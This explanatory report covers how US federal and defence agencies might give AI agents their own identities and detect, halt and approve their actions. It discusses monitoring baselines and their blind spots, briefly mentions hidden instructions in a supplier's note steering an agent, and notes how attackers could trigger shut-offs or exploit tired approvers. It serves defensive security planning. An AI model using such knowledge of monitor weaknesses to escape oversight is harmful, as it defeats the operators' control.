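Jim St. Clair and Adam McBride argue in Nextgov's *Federal zero trust faces challenges with AI agents* that federal agencies will drift into running AI agents as service accounts unless their leaders intervene. St. Clair leads a task group on agent identity at ATARC, which brings together government and industry, and McBride manages identity systems at the Department of Health and Human Services.

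Using service accounts for agents is attractive because an agency already has tools to manage these accounts and review boards that understand them, and it needs no new policy. Its staff also know how to disable an account in an emergency.

St. Clair and McBride object that service accounts are already the place where agencies most often break their own zero-trust commitments. They want a separate class of identity for agents, with different habits:

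| | Service accounts as agencies often run them | What St. Clair and McBride want for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | A fixed secret that staff rarely replace | One that expires within minutes |
| Permissions | Broad, permanent and seldom rechecked | Narrow and limited to one task |
| Records | Little to connect an action with its cause | Who deployed the agent, and for whom it acted |

Agencies tolerated these weaknesses because they had a known number of service accounts, and the number grew slowly. Agents could multiply it quickly.

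The ATARC group calculated that 1,000 agents can generate about 7.4 million authentication events a day, 148 times as many as 1,000 people. This assumes one event every 12 seconds for each agent and about 50 a day for each person. The total depends heavily on how the agents log in, and agents that reuse a token for five minutes would contact their issuer far less often. The load is a poor argument against service accounts, because credentials that expire within minutes would add to it.

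The article covers federal agencies in general. On paper, the Pentagon's rules on separate identities are stricter, apart from an exception for some cloud tools.

The disagreement is partly about terminology. A service account used only by the supply agent, with narrow permissions and an hourly certificate from SPIFFE, would provide most of what St. Clair and McBride ask for. It would not record which officer the agent was acting for, but a delegation token could. The ordering system might also be unable to distinguish the agent's account from an ordinary script's, which it would need to do if the base wanted stricter limits for agents because their behaviour is less predictable.

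A separate class of identity would give reviewers a reason to ask about such limits. Writing this class into policy and contracts would take time, and agencies are unlikely to stop deploying agents while they wait. St. Clair and McBride say the standards are mature and the real obstacle is contract wording, but Otsuka and colleagues were less confident about the standards.

St. Clair and McBride also propose steps an agency could take within 90 days: putting one executive in charge of agent identity, running a low-risk pilot with cryptographic credentials, and having its lawyers start work on how to keep records of agents' decisions. A base could do much the same with a well-managed service account and move to a new kind of identity later.

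### Birth certificates for agents

The intelligence community still lacks a common way to identify agents across its agencies. Its chief information officer, Douglas Cossa, proposed digital birth certificates for people, devices and agents at a conference in August 2026, Breaking Defense reported. Agencies would use that identity to decide what an agent may do, and would enforce detailed rules on the data it can reach.

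Cossa's office has invested in a shared identity service, which it planned to begin testing in operational settings in autumn 2026. No results appear to be public, so the birth certificate is still more a goal than a design.

When an agent from one agency asks another for data, a shared system would let the second agency learn who created the agent and who is responsible for it. But a digital birth certificate, like a paper one, would not prove that whoever presents it is the one named on it. An intruder who had copied the agent's private key could present the agent's certificate too. Agencies would also need a reliable way to tell one another that an agent had been retired, or they might continue to accept its identity.

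### How monitoring might reveal a captured agent

The Five Eyes agencies recommend recording an agent's prompts, tool calls and use of memory as well as its final actions, then comparing them with a baseline of normal behaviour. A thief using the supply agent's key might ask about a squadron the agent has never served, read the records of every depot instead of the nearest few, or file an order without first checking stock. None of these would prove a theft, but each would be worth investigating.

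The agencies also suggest comparing an agent's stated plans with its actions. If the supply agent's own log shows a search for fuel pumps while the stock database shows the same account reading ammunition records, somebody else may be using the account. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note could produce the same mismatch. To protect the logs, the agencies advise keeping agents in closed-off areas without write access to the logs.

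A baseline is hard to set because an agent's normal behaviour varies. Models have some randomness built in, the background text differs between tasks, and the data the agent reads keeps changing. A new model or a new mission can make an old baseline useless. If a squadron deploys overnight in an emergency, its officers will order unfamiliar parts at strange hours for delivery to a new address, which could look very much like a theft.

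If the base loosens the baseline to allow for this, a patient thief becomes harder to detect, but tightening it gives staff more false alarms. At one call every two seconds, the supply agent makes 43,200 calls a day. An alarm that wrongly flagged one call in a thousand would go off about 43 times a day, and checking each one for ten minutes would take someone more than seven hours. Grouping related calls would reduce the work.

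The agencies warn that detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may miss an intruder who uses a trusted identity until something clearly abnormal happens. They give no figures for how often monitoring catches a captured agent, and no one else appears to have published any.

Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told the conference where Cossa spoke, "We need to know we were compromised in minutes and not months." The command wants access to its networks to depend on a device's health and location, as well as behaviour. Health and location should be more useful than behaviour for spotting a stolen agent credential, since the supply agent's server stays in one place however much its queries vary.

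An alarm within minutes would be quick enough in some cases but not in others. It could have prevented the theft from Cloudflare's Salesforce system if the Drift intruders' first login had triggered it, but it might have come too late if nothing had triggered it until they began copying data days later.

### Automatic shut-off could halt a mission

Bradley also wants networks to defend themselves automatically, with "agentic defense against agentic offense". People cannot review logs fast enough to stop a thief who needs only a few minutes. In a July follow-up to the Five Eyes guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) likewise listed ways to interrupt or halt an agent among the controls organisations may need.

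But false alarms would then interrupt the supply agent as well as waste an analyst's time. If each of the 43 false alarms stopped the agent for 15 minutes, it would be out of action for nearly 11 hours a day. An enemy could also trigger the shut-off deliberately. An intruder with a stolen token who could not get a harmful order approved might submit absurd ones until the network disabled the agent, perhaps just when the squadron most needed parts.

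The Five Eyes agencies advise that an agent in an uncertain situation should stop and refer the matter to a person. That suits routine office purchasing, but on a ship in combat, stopping might be more dangerous than carrying on. The agencies also recommend designs that keep some functions working after others fail, and rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. After an alarm, the supply agent might still read stock records and file orders of the usual size to known addresses, while larger orders waited for an officer.

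The base could also replace the agent's credential instead of stopping the agent. The issuer would cancel the agent's key, check through attestation that the real agent was running on its own server, and accept a new key from it. A thief with a copy of the old key would lose access once any tokens obtained with it expired, and the agent would pause only briefly. This would not remove an intruder who controlled the server or one posing as an officer.

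Whichever response the base chooses, someone on duty should be able to overrule it.

### Human approval and its limits

The agencies want a person to approve any action that could do serious damage or would be hard to reverse. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. A person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. For actions of moderate risk, the agencies suggest approval by several agents. The riskiest actions would also need a person's approval.

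Agreement among agents can be weak evidence that they are right if they all rely on the same information, as Doug and Mira did in *Agents of Chaos*. Several agents that read the same false entry in a stock database could all approve the same bad order.

Human approval depends on having enough people. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer has the staff and contract support for it (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas would let agents run without a person only if the agency had analysed its networks and risks, given the agents minimal permissions and set up continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favours keeping humans in the loop and thinks AI already poses a real threat to security.

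Even a well-staffed office can suffer from approval fatigue, the unthinking clicking that NIST warned about. Because nearly all the requests are legitimate, people learn that careful reading almost never changes the answer. Suppose an officer approves 18 orders an hour, or 144 in an eight-hour shift, and one in every 10,000 comes from a thief. The officer would see a malicious order about once every 69 shifts, with thousands of genuine orders in between.

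Fatigue is likely to be worse during operations. Bradley expects attackers to increasingly exploit "human frailty", including exhaustion after sustained operations, and wants defences that limit the damage from one person's mistake. A thief who knew a unit's routine could submit an order at the end of a long night shift.

The best remedy is probably for the base to ask officers to approve only the riskiest orders. It could also highlight what is unusual about each one, such as a new address, and occasionally add a false order to the queue to see whether officers notice. If they approve it, the approval step offers little protection, and the base could reduce the agent's permissions until it has fixed the problem.

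### What the defence authorisation acts require

Congress sets many of the Pentagon's duties in an annual National Defense Authorization Act. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 gave the defense secretary 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to develop a cybersecurity policy for AI systems. It also required a report on threats and security measures by 31 August, according to the machine-generated summary in AGORA's database entry, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025).

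Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a further measure, which calls for a framework of cyber and physical security standards for certain AI technologies. A steering committee on advanced AI must also report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The report must include a policy for adopting and governing advanced systems and a forecast that covers AI agents, according to LawAI. These duties are broad, and none of these descriptions mentions how the Pentagon should protect an agent's credentials.

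The bill for fiscal 2027 may be more specific. The version senators reported in June, U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has a section on security standards for the department's agents and another on phishing-resistant logins, which could make it harder to pose as an officer. It also has a section on using AI agents "at scale and speed", so it promotes the rapid adoption that worries the Five Eyes agencies as well as the standards they want.

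These sections are not yet law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text of a negotiated bill on 8 December 2026. The House released its own version the same day, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot programme for automated tools that manage the security of data in AI systems. Such tools generally find sensitive data and check who can reach it, so they might reveal an agent with too much access.

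A separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), deals more directly with what happens after an intrusion. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it in June, and it has not become law. Before the Pentagon could deploy a high-consequence AI system, a senior official would have to confirm that the system had logs, continuous monitoring and clear procedures for trained operators to override it or shut it down. The system would also need a fallback plan to keep the mission going after a compromise.

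The bill's definition of high-consequence uses mentions mission-critical logistics, but the list of categories the defense secretary must designate omits them. So the supply agent would probably come under these rules only if the secretary chose to include it.
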